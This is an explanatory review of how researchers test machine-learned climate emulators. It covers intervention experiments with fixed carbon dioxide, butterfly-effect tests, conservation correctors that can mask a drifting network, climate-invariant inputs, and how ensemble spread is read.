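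Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*, tested a version of NeuralGCM by warming only the sea. For each degree of sea warming, its near-surface air warmed by 0.97 K in the 2 K experiment and 0.75 K in the 4 K experiment, compared with 1.05 K in physics-based models. But the tropical air around the base of the stratosphere cooled far too much. The team thinks NeuralGCM had learned from its ERA5 training data that the stratosphere cools as the sea warms. The excess cooling probably also affected the winds. The southern jet stream, a band of strong westerly wind, moved 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, while in physics-based models it moved 0.38 degrees towards the pole.

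A network can also match the record by memorizing it. cBottle probably did this with the cycle of winds above the equator, which it matched only in its training years. It generates each map independently, so it cannot carry a cycle forward from one month to the next, and no other AIMIP model produced a regular cycle. But after 2014, cBottle's land temperatures still rose and fell with ERA5's from year to year, with a detrended correlation of 0.87, although they were too low. The same model can therefore respond to its inputs when predicting one variable and reproduce memorized training data when predicting another.

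### Holding carbon dioxide fixed

To find out which input produces a trend, researchers change one input and leave the others alone. They call this an intervention. Baxter and colleagues did this with ACE2-ERA5, the original version of ACE2, which receives carbon dioxide as an input. They ran it 37 times with the observed sea temperatures and the observed rise in carbon dioxide, starting the runs ten days apart in 1980. Then they repeated all the runs with the same sea temperatures but held carbon dioxide at its average over the training years.

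ACE2-ERA5 reproduced the land warming when carbon dioxide rose, but when carbon dioxide was held fixed, its simulated land stopped warming, even though the sea warmed exactly as before. In the matching pair of physics-based experiments, fixing carbon dioxide reduced land warming only from 0.90 to 0.60 K. ACE2-ERA5 had learned something close to the rule y = 0.9 c.

The table gives the share of each trend that remained without the rise in carbon dioxide. The physics-based experiments also held aerosols and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.

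| Trend, 1981–2014 | Physics-based models | ACE2-ERA5 |
|---|---|---|
| Land temperature | About two-thirds | Almost none |
| Temperature high above the tropics | Most | Almost none |
| Summer wind pattern over Europe, position and strength | 31% | 31% |
| Summer wind pattern over Europe, strength only | 69% | 68% |

For the European winds, each input accounted for almost exactly the same share of the trend in ACE2-ERA5 as in the physics-based models. But the trend was too weak in both, so these are matching shares of an incorrect total. The table also shows that a conclusion about one variable can't be assumed to hold for another.

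Before anyone ran this kind of test on ACE2's trends, Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends* that it matched regional trends at least as well as physics-based models did. It was the best of all the models at reproducing how warming in the middle latitudes varies with height. The researchers suggested that the carbon dioxide input might give ACE2 extra information about the changing climate. The fixed runs support that suggestion, but they also make the good scores less reassuring.

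The developers of ACE2 have since found the same fault in its successor. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, report that the new model follows the observed global warming from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05 K. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level, the surface warming between 1980 and 2019 fell to roughly half that in ERA5. They say this drop is too large to be physical and call the model's use of carbon dioxide a shortcut. The effect in the stratosphere was roughly correct, however, because the observed cooling disappeared from the same runs and carbon dioxide is its main cause.

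An intervention has a limit of its own, because it splits a trend in one particular way. If f is the emulator's rule, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the start and end of the period, then

f(s₁, c₁) − f(s₀, c₀) = [ f(s₁, c₀) − f(s₀, c₀) ] + [ f(s₁, c₁) − f(s₁, c₀) ]

The fixed run measures the first bracket, and the second is the remainder. If the two inputs act separately, the order in which they are changed does not matter. But suppose the emulator had learned y = 0.9 · s · c. Holding either carbon dioxide or the sea at zero would then remove all the warming, so either run alone would suggest that the input that was still changing had no effect. Adding a second run, with rising carbon dioxide over an unchanged sea, would reveal that the warming depends on both inputs changing together.

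Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, say that AI used in climate modelling must at minimum allow such experiments. Outside influences must enter a model explicitly enough for a user to vary each one independently. The AIMIP models fail this requirement for carbon dioxide because the protocol omits it as an input. Clark and colleagues kept carbon dioxide as an input and avoided the shortcut by varying it independently of sea temperature in the training simulations.

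Passing an intervention test shows that the emulator responds to the changed input as the physics-based models do over the tested range. This is much better evidence for a projection than a matching trend, because a projection also changes the inputs. Passing the test does not show that the steps between input and output are right.

### Disturbing an idealised atmosphere

Some of those steps have known answers. Theory and observations establish how a wave spreads or how wind adjusts to pressure, so researchers can test them without an observed future. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from x̄, the average atmosphere for a season, which is smoother than any single day in the training data. Pangu-Weather, written N, would normally change this average state, so they subtracted the change at every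 step:

x(t + 1) = N( x(t) ) − [ N(x̄) − x̄ ]

Nothing moves when x equals x̄, so any motion comes from a disturbance that the researchers add. They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents this.

It did not happen in any of the four experiments. When they heated the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 K per day, waves spread gradually into both hemispheres over the next 20 days. A dip in the winter jet stream over the western Pacific grew into a chain of storms with realistic fronts. In the third experiment, they lowered the pressure surface in one place but left the wind there unchanged. Within an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. By the sixth hour, the Earth's rotation had turned the wind until it blew nearly along the pressure contours, about when theory predicts.

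The last experiment placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals did not intensify, while stronger ones became hurricanes. The researchers also reran a storm that had grown rapidly, this time with all the water vapour removed, and it decayed. Removing the vapour intervenes on a cause, since hurricanes draw their energy from its condensation.

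Pangu-Weather had therefore learned rules about how air moves that also work in an unfamiliar state. The agreement is mostly qualitative, because Hakim and Masanam did not run a physics-based model alongside Pangu-Weather. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports a similar test on ocean waves, in which the model's swell crossed the ocean as wave theory predicts, even from a starting state far outside the training data. But the model contains no sea ice and cannot directly represent how ice weakens waves, so this success does not extend to icy seas.

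Another version of the test corrects one variable during a forecast. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes 60-day forecasts in which researchers gave four machine-learned models perfect values for temperature, wind or pressure. In a physically consistent model, correcting the temperature should also improve the wind forecast. In two general-purpose foundation models, the corrections spread sensibly to other variables, even in the tropics, where scientists had long assumed that this mostly fails. The four models behaved very differently, so we can infer little about the others from Pangu-Weather's success.

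### Relations between variables

Tests over days can miss errors that build up over years. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) reports a two-year run of Pangu-Weather in which the air about 1.5 kilometres up became 8.4 K colder than in ERA5. The atmosphere nevertheless stayed in hydrostatic balance, meaning that the pressure at each height matched the weight of the air above. This balance fixes the thickness of a layer of air between pressures p₁ and p₂:

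thickness = 29.3 · T · ln( p₁ / p₂ ) metres

where T is the average temperature of the layer in kelvin. Between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, each degree of cooling makes the layer about 20 metres thinner, so 8.4 K should lower its top by about 170 metres. In Pangu-Weather it fell by 152 metres. The temperature and the height were consistent with each other, and both were wrong. Passing a balance test rules out one kind of unphysical state, but many balanced states are possible and only one of them is correct.

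Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that Pangu-Weather's wind and pressure became less consistent with each other as a forecast went on. Its maps still looked plausible, but a meteorologist would infer implausible vertical motion and rain from them.

Other relations concern trends. Warming high above the tropics depends on moisture near the surface, so physics-based runs with a larger increase in humidity should warm more at that height. In Baxter and colleagues' comparison they did, with a correlation of 0.60. The AIMIP runs had a similar correlation of 0.50, or 0.41 without MD-1.5. The emulators had learned roughly the right relation, but their trends were scattered over an area 12 times as large as those of the physics-based runs, so a relation can hold across models that predict very different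 amounts of warming.

The same study checked the southern jet stream, which has moved towards the pole in summer. Theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the polar region. ACE2.1 and ArchesWeatherGen reproduced the shift without the growing contrast, so both would have passed a test of the jet stream alone.

NeuralGCM has a similar gap over land. Its summer temperature anomalies there last about as long as they should, relative to anomalies over the sea. But in nature, part of this persistence comes from rain stored in the soil. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* measured the correlation between evaporation and the rain that fell 14 to 30 days earlier. The correlation in NeuralGCM was only 19 per cent of that in ERA5. NeuralGCM's persistence may be good enough to estimate how long warm spells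 last, but it is poor evidence about how a drought would worsen a heatwave.

### Tiny changes and predictions of the past

The butterfly effect provides a test of how small disturbances grow. In the simplest kind of chaos, an initial error e₀ grows at a constant rate λ, and the time until it reaches a size E that spoils the forecast is

t = ln( E / e₀ ) / λ

Smaller errors grow faster in the atmosphere, so better measurements can't extend forecasts without limit. If errors of every size doubled every two days, making the initial error a thousand times smaller would always add about 20 days of useful forecast. But suppose an error takes two days to spread from one scale to the next larger one, one day at the scale below, half a day at the scale below that, and so on. However small it starts, the error then spreads through all the scales in at most 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 days. Meteorologists call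 this limit the real butterfly effect.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models behave this way, with the tiniest errors growing by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the standard machine-learned models they tested, errors of every size grew at the same rate, so these models are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect.

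The team also trained networks to predict the past by giving them today's weather and having them produce yesterday's. A network trained on ERA5 made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting several days back should be nearly impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and calculating that smoothing in reverse makes the smallest errors grow explosively.

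To find out why the weather models lack the butterfly effect, they trained networks with the same design and loss on the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, behaved like the weather models. Networks trained on all the variables, at short intervals, had rapid, butterfly-like error growth and could not predict the past, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The missing butterfly effect therefore comes from training data that leave out small and fast processes.

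The official versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the butterfly effect. In the version with one-hour steps, errors grow more like those in a physics-based model, but forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment, because the one-hour version also produces small-scale variations that ERA5 barely contains, so some of the error growth may be an artefact.

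Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing butterfly effect can be an advantage, because a network can learn the average influence of small-scale processes on large-scale weather without inheriting their fast-growing errors. Many physics-based models similarly leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computing to simulate and hardly affect the weather. But the small processes that the training data omit do affect it. The team therefore considers the omission useful for forecasting large-scale weather some days ahead but a flaw in representing the physics of the atmosphere, probably with the most serious consequences in long climate simulations.

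That last judgement is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it, because they measure error growth over days, not the response to a forcing. A climate projection averages over the weather, so an emulator could fail the butterfly test and still predict land warming correctly. The failure matters more to someone estimating how far ahead a forecast can be useful.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the butterfly effect in four newer ensemble models and concluded that such models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth of small differences. The clearest failure was the ensemble version of NeuralGCM, whose very small initial differences did not grow as expected. In the other three models, the small-scale differences were already about as large as they could get, which left little growth to test. The study was also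 limited to forecasts that started from a single day in June 2021.

### Compensating errors in physics-based models

A defender of emulators can reply that physics-based models also get right answers for wrong reasons, because their errors can cancel. The southern jet stream is an example. Baxter and colleagues measured its shift as the change in wind on its polar side minus the change on its equatorward side, and found similar values in ERA5 (2.71 metres per second) and physics-based models (3.03). But the temperature contrast that should accompany the shift grew by 1.55 K in the models and only 0.84 K in ERA5. The air high above the edge of Antarctica cooled by 0.60 K in the models but warmed slightly in ERA5.

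*AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* found that in the physics-based model SHiELD, extreme summer heat departs from normal by 13 per cent too much and extreme winter cold by 18 per cent too little. These errors mostly cancel in statistics for the whole year, and the emulators trained on SHiELD reproduced both. Errors may also cancel in hybrid models such as NeuralGCM. Rucker and colleagues point out that its equations drift unless users fix the average surface pressure, so its network may have learned to offset faults in the equations as well as to represent clouds and rain.

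The reply is correct, so physics-based models should have to pass the same tests. It also weakens any test that uses them as the standard. The 0.60 K of land warming without rising carbon dioxide comes from only seven model runs, and the true figure could be somewhat different. But the error would have to be much larger for ACE2-ERA5 to be right, because its land did not warm at all. Physics-based models would have to be wrong that a warmer sea warms the land. That warming follows from the behaviour of moist air and does not depend on how modellers tuned the clouds.

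## Building conservation laws into a model, and what a closed budget shows

Warming changes many of the relationships that a neural network can learn from past weather, but it does not change conservation laws. In any climate, water that evaporates from the sea must either stay in the air or fall as rain or snow. Ordinary training does not make a network obey such laws, so several groups have built them into their models. Accounting for every tonne of water may add less to a simulation's reliability than people assume.

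### The budgets of dry air, water and energy

Each law takes the form of a budget for the whole atmosphere. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI Weather Prediction Models Using Global Mass and Energy Conservation Schemes*, write out three of them. In simplified notation, with ⟨ ⟩ for a sum over the globe, they are

dry air:  d⟨D⟩/dt = 0

water:  d⟨W⟩/dt = ⟨E⟩ − ⟨P⟩

energy:  d⟨A⟩/dt = ⟨R⟩ − ⟨S⟩

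D is the mass of dry air, which should never change. W is the water in the air, E is evaporation and P is precipitation. A is the energy of the air, including the latent heat of its water vapour. R is the net radiation entering at the top of the atmosphere, and S is the net energy passing from the air into the surface.

Small imbalances matter because a climate simulation repeats them thousands of times. The air above one square metre of ground weighs about 10 tonnes, and warming it by 1 K takes about 10 million joules. An error that adds one watt per square metre would warm the air by only 0.002 K in a six-hour step, which hardly affects the training loss. Over a year it would add about 3 K if nothing offset it. In practice warmer air loses more heat, so the simulation may stabilise, but in the wrong climate. For comparison, doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts per square metre.

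The training data do not close these budgets exactly either. ERA5 does not strictly conserve mass or energy, because each blend with observations can add or remove some of both. Physics-based models have gaps in their budgets too. Clark and colleagues found that SHiELD's atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre more than its known energy sources supply, and this surplus is about the same in every climate they checked. When they built energy conservation into their emulator, they included the surplus, so the emulator conserves energy only as well as SHiELD does.

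### Soft and hard constraints

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) presents two general ways to make a neural network obey conservation laws and compares them on a climate problem. The networks predicted how clouds and convection heat and moisten a column of air on a simulated planet covered by water. Four laws applied to each column, one each for energy, water, sunlight and heat radiation.

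A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss:

L = a · (violation of the laws)² + (1 − a) · (prediction error)²

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. The network can still break the laws, but doing so raises the loss.

A hard constraint makes it impossible for the model to violate the conservation laws. The network predicts all but four of the outputs, and fixed formulas based on the four laws calculate the rest. If the network predicts that 101 units of water evaporate and the air keeps 1 of them, a formula sets the rainfall to 100.

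Raising the soft constraint's weight, a, reduced the violations but increased the prediction error. The hard constraint avoided most of this trade-off. Its average error was within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's, and it broke the laws by only about a billionth of a per cent. Both constraints also improved the prediction of a column's total heating and moistening, which appears in the energy budget. They did not improve the prediction of rainfall or of the separate parts of that total, which the law constrains only weakly.

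### The correctors in ACE2, FuXi and CAMulator

Climate emulators mostly use a different kind of hard constraint, called a corrector. The network predicts every variable, and a fixed step then adjusts one of them so that the budget closes. Developers usually include this step in training, so the loss measures error in the corrected output.

ACE2 first sets impossible negative values, such as negative rainfall, to zero. It then restores the global mass of dry air, multiplies rainfall everywhere by one factor so that the global water budget closes, and finally closes the water budget of each column of air. It has no energy corrector, though Clark and colleagues added one in their 2026 version. ACE2 has run stably for 1,000 years with forcings that repeat every year, but that run alone does not show how much the correctors contributed to its stability.

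Sha and colleagues built a similar sequence into a version of the weather model FuXi:

1. Set negative humidity and rainfall to zero.
2. Adjust the humidity of the lower atmosphere so that the mass of dry air stays at its initial value.
3. Multiply rainfall everywhere by one factor to close the water budget.
4. Adjust the temperature everywhere to close the energy budget.

The order matters because each step changes a quantity used in the next. Adjusting the humidity changes how much water the air holds, which changes how much rain is needed to balance the water budget. The energy budget comes last because it also depends on the humidity.

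The team trained FuXi with and without the correctors and tested both versions on 2020 and 2021. The correctors reduced the imbalance in dry air by 80 to 95 per cent and nearly eliminated the other two imbalances, though rounding errors prevented exact closure. Rainfall forecasts also improved. Without the correctors, FuXi's rainfall score at one and two days ahead was about 20 per cent worse than that of HRES, ECMWF's physics-based forecast. With them, its score was slightly worse than that of HRES for the first three days and 5 to 7 per cent better after that.

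Sha and colleagues also report typical gains of 5 per cent for variables such as temperature and pressure. This overstates the correctors' effect, because the detailed results show gains over HRES, which the version without correctors also beat on these variables. The correctors accounted for only part of the margin over HRES, and their contribution appeared from about the fourth day and grew with time.

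The improvement in rainfall has a convincing explanation. Networks trained to minimise squared error tend to blur their forecasts and spread drizzle over places that should stay dry. Suppose the right total is 100 units and the network adds 5 units of drizzle over deserts. The corrector multiplies all the rain by 100/105, so the storms the network had predicted correctly become about 5 per cent too weak. This increases the loss, which the network can reduce by leaving the deserts dry.

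CAMulator shows the same effect. It emulates CAM6, a physics-based model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, and uses nearly the same correctors as FuXi, except that it conserves dry air by adjusting surface pressure instead of humidity. In *CAMulator*, Chapman, Schreck and colleagues (2025) found that the emulator had nearly twice as many dry days as CAM6, which rains lightly too often. The emulator was closer to observations than the model it was trained on, but a perfect-model test would count the difference as an error.

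The team also ran CAMulator with the correctors switched off. Its atmosphere lost mass, water and energy for about two weeks and then settled into a steady but wrong state. CAMulator could run indefinitely with or without the correctors, so it needed them to keep the budgets right but not to stay stable.

### A rainfall error behind a closed budget

A corrector can also keep a network's errors from affecting the loss. Suppose the network's raw rainfall totals 80 units over the globe, but the water budget requires 100. The corrector multiplies the rainfall everywhere by 1.25. If the network doubles its rainfall everywhere, the raw total becomes 160, the factor halves to 0.625, and the corrected map stays the same. A loss that measures only the corrected map is therefore the same whether the raw total is 80, 160 or the correct 100.

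In July 2026, three of CAMulator's developers reported that this had caused trouble while they were training its second version. Chapman, Schreck and Sha (2026), in *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators*, write the corrector as

C(P) = Q · P / ⟨P⟩,  where Q = ⟨E⟩ − d⟨W⟩/dt

P is the raw rainfall map, ⟨P⟩ is its total, and Q is the total that the water budget requires. The corrected map C(P) is P multiplied by the correction factor r = Q / ⟨P⟩. The required correction is r − 1, or 25 per cent in the example with a raw total of 80. Multiplying P by any positive number k also multiplies ⟨P⟩ by k, so the corrected map stays the same and C(kP) = C(P).

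The table shows what happened over 18 epochs, or passes through the training data. The errors are relative to CAM6.

| | At the start | After 18 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Required correction | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Error in raw global rainfall | −4.0% | −19.8% |
| Error in corrected global rainfall | −1.7% | −0.5% |

Every corrected output closed the water budget to the computer's precision, and the corrected total became more accurate. Anyone who checked only these outputs would have concluded that training was going well. The figures in the last column are consistent, since raw rainfall at 80.2 per cent of the right amount, multiplied by 1.241, gives 99.5 per cent.

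The team ruled out several other explanations for the drift. CAM6's own data needed an average correction of only 0.024 per cent, so the drift did not come from the data. A second training run drifted further, with corrections above 60 per cent at some steps. The mass and energy corrections stayed near 0.01 per cent, so the network was not failing in general. Calculating the global sums more precisely changed the correction by only tenths of a per cent.

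The formula explains why nothing corrected the raw rainfall, but not why it decreased rather than increased. Chapman and colleagues suggest that training on other variables may have affected rainfall, since they share weights with it. The squared-error loss is another possible cause. A network that predicts a heavy storm in slightly the wrong place is penalised both where it predicted rain and where the rain fell, so predicting less rain lowers the expected penalty.

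To find what would prevent the drift, they trained four versions from the same starting point. The loss used either the corrected or the raw rainfall, with or without a soft penalty on the imbalance. The table gives the required correction for each version.

| Rainfall used in the loss | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Rose to 60–70%, then partly fell | 0.5% on average |
| Raw | 1.1% on average | 0.1% on average |

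Only the version with neither safeguard kept drifting, and its raw rainfall fell to about 40 per cent below CAM6's. Either safeguard alone prevented the drift. The results don't show which of the three stable versions is best, because the team trained each one only once, for four epochs, and their corrections varied more from step to step than from version to version.

For the full model, the team made both changes. The loss now measures the raw prediction and includes the penalty

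0.1 · (r − 1)²

while the corrector still adjusts the output. The required correction fell from 24 per cent to below 1 per cent within one epoch and stayed near zero for the next 64. On its own, this is weak evidence that the network improved, because the penalty directly rewards a small correction. It is more encouraging that the raw rainfall also returned to about CAM6's level.

Chapman and colleagues did not show that the drift made the corrected output worse. They did not compare the forecast skill of the raw predictions or test the repaired model in long simulations. Their evidence also comes from only one emulator and one corrector. A large correction is still a concern because it multiplies rainfall by the same factor everywhere, so it cannot repair a regional error. Nobody has tested whether a simulation remains stable when it needs such corrections at every step.

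ACE2 uses the same rainfall corrector, and its loss is also computed on the corrected output, with no penalty for the imbalance. Its raw rainfall could therefore have drifted in the same way. The published checks of ACE2's water budget and rainfall do not show whether it did, because they use corrected values and do not include the correction factor. Chapman and colleagues do not claim that ACE2 has the problem.

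When a network has a corrector, the budget closes whatever the network predicts, so a closed budget is no evidence about the network. The size of the correction is much more informative, and developers can publish it with almost no extra work. If the correction grows during training, or in a warmer climate, users have a warning that they could not get from the corrected output.

### How ACE2-SOM's corrector produced a false drop in rainfall

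Even a small correction would not prove that the rainfall is right, because the required total Q depends on the network's own predictions of evaporation and humidity. If the network predicts 10 per cent too much evaporation while the amount of water in the air stays constant, the corrector will produce 10 per cent too much rain and the budget will still close.

When Clark and colleagues abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide in ACE2-SOM, the model's atmosphere warmed far too fast. Warmer air holds more vapour, so the water in the simulated air rose by almost 10 millimetres (measured as the depth of liquid it would form) in 90 days. Evaporation increased only modestly, so the water budget could close only if less rain fell.

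Average global rainfall is about 3 millimetres a day. If evaporation stays at 3 millimetres and the air gains 1 millimetre of water a day, the corrector has to reduce rainfall to

P = 3 − 1 = 2 millimetres a day

ACE2-SOM's rainfall dropped by almost 1 millimetre a day at the start, roughly ten times as much as in SHiELD and other physics-based models. Clark and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the corrector, which turned an error in humidity into an error in rainfall.

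The false drop in rainfall came mostly from balancing the moisture budget when the emulator moistened the air too fast. An analyst who looked only at the direction of the change might mistake it for an exaggerated real effect, because rainfall should decrease somewhat when carbon dioxide rises abruptly. The versions trained on simulations that varied carbon dioxide and sea temperature separately no longer moistened the air too fast, and their rainfall followed SHiELD's closely.

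### Energy conservation in a warmer climate

In the same study, Clark and colleagues tested whether an energy constraint helps an emulator outside its original training regime. They used two sets of training data, one that included simulations in which carbon dioxide varied at random and one that did not, and trained networks with and without the constraint on each.

The energy corrector adds the same number of degrees to the air everywhere:

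δT = (energy that should have entered − energy gained) / heat capacity of the air

If the air has gained too much energy, δT is negative and the whole atmosphere cools slightly.

The constraint made no robust difference when the sea was 4 K warmer. Networks trained without the random simulations responded too quickly to an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, and the constraint only partly corrected this.

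The constraint was no longer critical for networks trained on the random simulations, which approximately conserved energy without it. In a climate with tripled carbon dioxide, the unconstrained network's average imbalance was about the same as SHiELD's, although the network's imbalance fluctuated more. This is better evidence about the network than a perfectly closed budget from a constrained network would be, because the unconstrained network could have failed the test.

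Clark and colleagues attribute the constraint's limited effect to its crudeness. It makes the energy of the air consistent with the flows at the top and bottom of the atmosphere, which are themselves predicted and may be wrong. The correction is the same everywhere, but the error may be concentrated over land or near the poles. With only two networks for each combination of data and constraint, the study could also have missed a small benefit. The team kept the constraint because it makes the emulator's behaviour easier to interpret and did no harm.

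CAMulator conserves dry air, water and energy, but when its developers warmed the sea by 2 K and 4 K, its surface air in the northern winter was colder than CAM6's. The largest errors were in polar regions and over sea ice. Chapman and colleagues think the likely reason is that CAMulator does not simulate how ice melts and changes the exchange of heat with the air. Closing the global energy budget does not make up for a missing process like this.

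### Inputs that change little with warming

Besides using conservation laws to restrict a network's outputs, researchers can use physics to change its inputs so that a warmer climate looks more like the training data. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier results that give a good reason to try this. A network that predicted the effects of clouds and convection did well in climates 1 to 2 K warmer than its training climate but made large errors at 4 K. The errors remained when researchers made the network conserve energy and water exactly.

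Humidity is one reason a network trained in one climate can fail in a warmer one. At 25 °C, a kilogram of air near sea level can hold about 20 grams of water vapour, and at 29 °C it can hold about 25. If the air is 80 per cent saturated in both cases, it contains 16 grams in the cooler climate and 20 in the warmer one. The higher amount may be outside the range of the network's training data, even though the relative humidity is the same. *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection* (2020) proposed giving the network relative humidity instead of the number of grams, which works because relative humidity changes fairly little as the climate warms.

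Beucler and colleagues replaced temperature with buoyancy, which measures how strongly the denser surrounding air would push up air rising from near the surface. Clouds depend more directly on buoyancy than on temperature, and buoyancy varies less between climates.

They tested the new inputs in simulations from three physics-based models, one of which had realistic continents. For two of the models, they trained networks in a climate 4 K colder than the reference and tested them in one 4 K warmer, a gap of 8 K. To avoid tuning the method to the test, they chose the new inputs using a smaller warming in one model and kept them fixed. The networks remained accurate across the climates. However, the tests used individual columns and supplied the correct inputs each time, whereas in a running climate model a network's errors alter its later inputs.

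Choosing such inputs by hand takes expertise and trial and error, and a poor choice can discard useful information. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, let a network find them instead. An encoder turns the temperature and water content at each height into three new numbers, and the training loss combines three aims:

L = w₁ · (error in reconstructing the original inputs) + w₂ · (error in predicting cloud processes) + w₃ · (distance between the two climates)

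The last term compares the new numbers in the present climate with those in a climate 4 K warmer. It sorts the values from each climate and measures the gaps between values of equal rank. An encoder could make these gaps zero by always producing the same number, but then it could not reconstruct the inputs or predict the clouds. Some information about the climate cannot be made the same in both, so the comparison leaves out one of the three numbers, and the network that predicts cloud processes does not receive that number.

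The method was tested on a simulated planet without land. The scores below are averages over several outputs. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the mean.

| Inputs | Present climate | 4 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Changing the inputs helped much more at 4 K than the energy constraint did in Clark and colleagues' study, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly. Even CERA lost more than a quarter of its score. When Liu and O'Gorman repeated the training from different random starting points, the hand-made inputs gave the most consistent results, which matters to someone who will use only one trained network.

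CERA needs examples of the warmer climate's temperature and humidity, but not the correct answers for that climate. These examples would probably come from a physics-based model, so some of that model's errors could enter through the inputs. The method also assumes that the same rule connects the new inputs to clouds in both climates. Liu and O'Gorman left radiation out of their main test because they could not assume that the same inputs would work for it.

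### What a physical core adds

A hybrid model such as NeuralGCM applies the equations of motion at every grid point, so the wind in one place has to be consistent with the pressure around it. A global corrector does not enforce this local consistency. The equations are probably why NeuralGCM predicted that land would warm in response to a warmer sea, when several emulators predicted that it would cool.

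A simulation with a physical core can still become unstable. Watt-Meyer and colleagues point out that about a third of the original NeuralGCM's simulations became unstable before they reached 30 years, while ACE2, which has no equations of motion, kept running. The learned part of a hybrid can also put the wrong heating into correct equations. Clark and colleagues expect the physical parts of hybrids to work in new climates, but note that it can be hard to separate what the network has learned from what the equations already do.

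Developers can also add physics for a single process. Clark and colleagues describe work by Mahesh and colleagues, who used a physics-based formula to calculate how extra carbon dioxide heats and cools cloudless air, then added the result to ACE's prediction at each step. With a modified network and a prescribed sea temperature, the model produced the expected changes in rainfall and evaporation after an abrupt rise in carbon dioxide. The method omits the rapid response of clouds, and nobody has shown that it works in long simulations where the sea can warm.

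Global budgets restrict a simulation much less than a physical core does. They rule out some wrong answers but leave far too many others to identify the right one. On a one-degree grid, temperature, humidity and two wind components in eight layers make about two million numbers, while the three global budgets provide only three equations. An atmosphere over a warmer sea can satisfy all three whether its land warms or cools, because heat missing from the land can be over the sea or have escaped to space. ACE2 conserves water exactly and still cools the land.

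## Reading agreement and disagreement in an ensemble

Modellers run an ensemble and treat the spread between its members as a measure of uncertainty, because neither a closed budget nor a single simulation shows how wrong a projection might be. The kind of uncertainty this spread measures depends on how the members differ.

| What differs between members | Uncertainty sampled | What the members still share |
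|---|---|---|
| Starting state of the atmosphere | Internal variability | The network, its training data and the forcing |
| Random noise added during the run | Internal variability, including the effects of processes too small for the grid | The same |
| Random starting point of training | What the data leave open for one network design | The design and the training data |
| The model itself | Model uncertainty | Any data, inputs and assumptions the developers have in common |

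Changing the starting state is the simplest method, and it shows how much chaotic weather contributes to the average July over a decade. Every run uses the same network, so this method doesn't show whether the network responds correctly to a warmer sea.

Retraining a network from different random starting points reveals a little more. When sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise together in the data, several rules fit equally well, and the retrained networks may learn different ones. Their predictions then diverge when the two inputs no longer rise together, which is a useful warning. But if one rule is much easier to learn, every network may learn it. Sun and colleagues trained their network five times on data without strong cyclones, and it still rarely predicted one.

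### Dividing the variance

With several models and several runs of each, an analyst can separate the sources of variation:

total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + forced variability

Internal variability is the variance between runs of one model at a given time, averaged over models and times. Model uncertainty is the variance between the models' average responses, averaged over time. Forced variability is the variance over time of the average across all models.

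Suppose that two runs of model A give 20 and 22 degrees for June, and two runs of model B give 25 and 27. Each run lies 1 degree from its model's average, so internal variability, measured as a variance, is 1. The models' averages are 21 and 26, each 2.5 degrees from the June average of 23.5, so model uncertainty is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. If every value is 4 degrees higher in July, each month's average lies 2 degrees from the two-month average, so forced variability is 2 squared, or 4. The three add up to 11.25, the variance of all eight numbers.

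This calculation needs no ground truth, so analysts can also apply it to a climate that nobody has observed. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the spread is the right size.

### Checking the spread against outcomes

Three common checks compare an ensemble with what happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the score used above for record-breaking weather, but without a threshold:

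CRPS = ∫ [ F(z) − 1{x ≤ z} ]² dz = E|X − x| − ½ · E|X − X′|

Here x is the outcome, F(z) is the share of the ensemble no higher than z, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the ensemble. Lower scores are better. Suppose one ensemble has members at 1 and 3 degrees, and another has both members at 2. If the outcome is 2, the first scores 0.5 and the second 0. If the outcome is 5, the first scores 2.5 and the second 3. The score rewards a narrow ensemble when it is right and penalises it more heavily than a wide one when it is wrong. Because the score mixes accuracy with spread, a good score alone doesn't establish that the spread is right.

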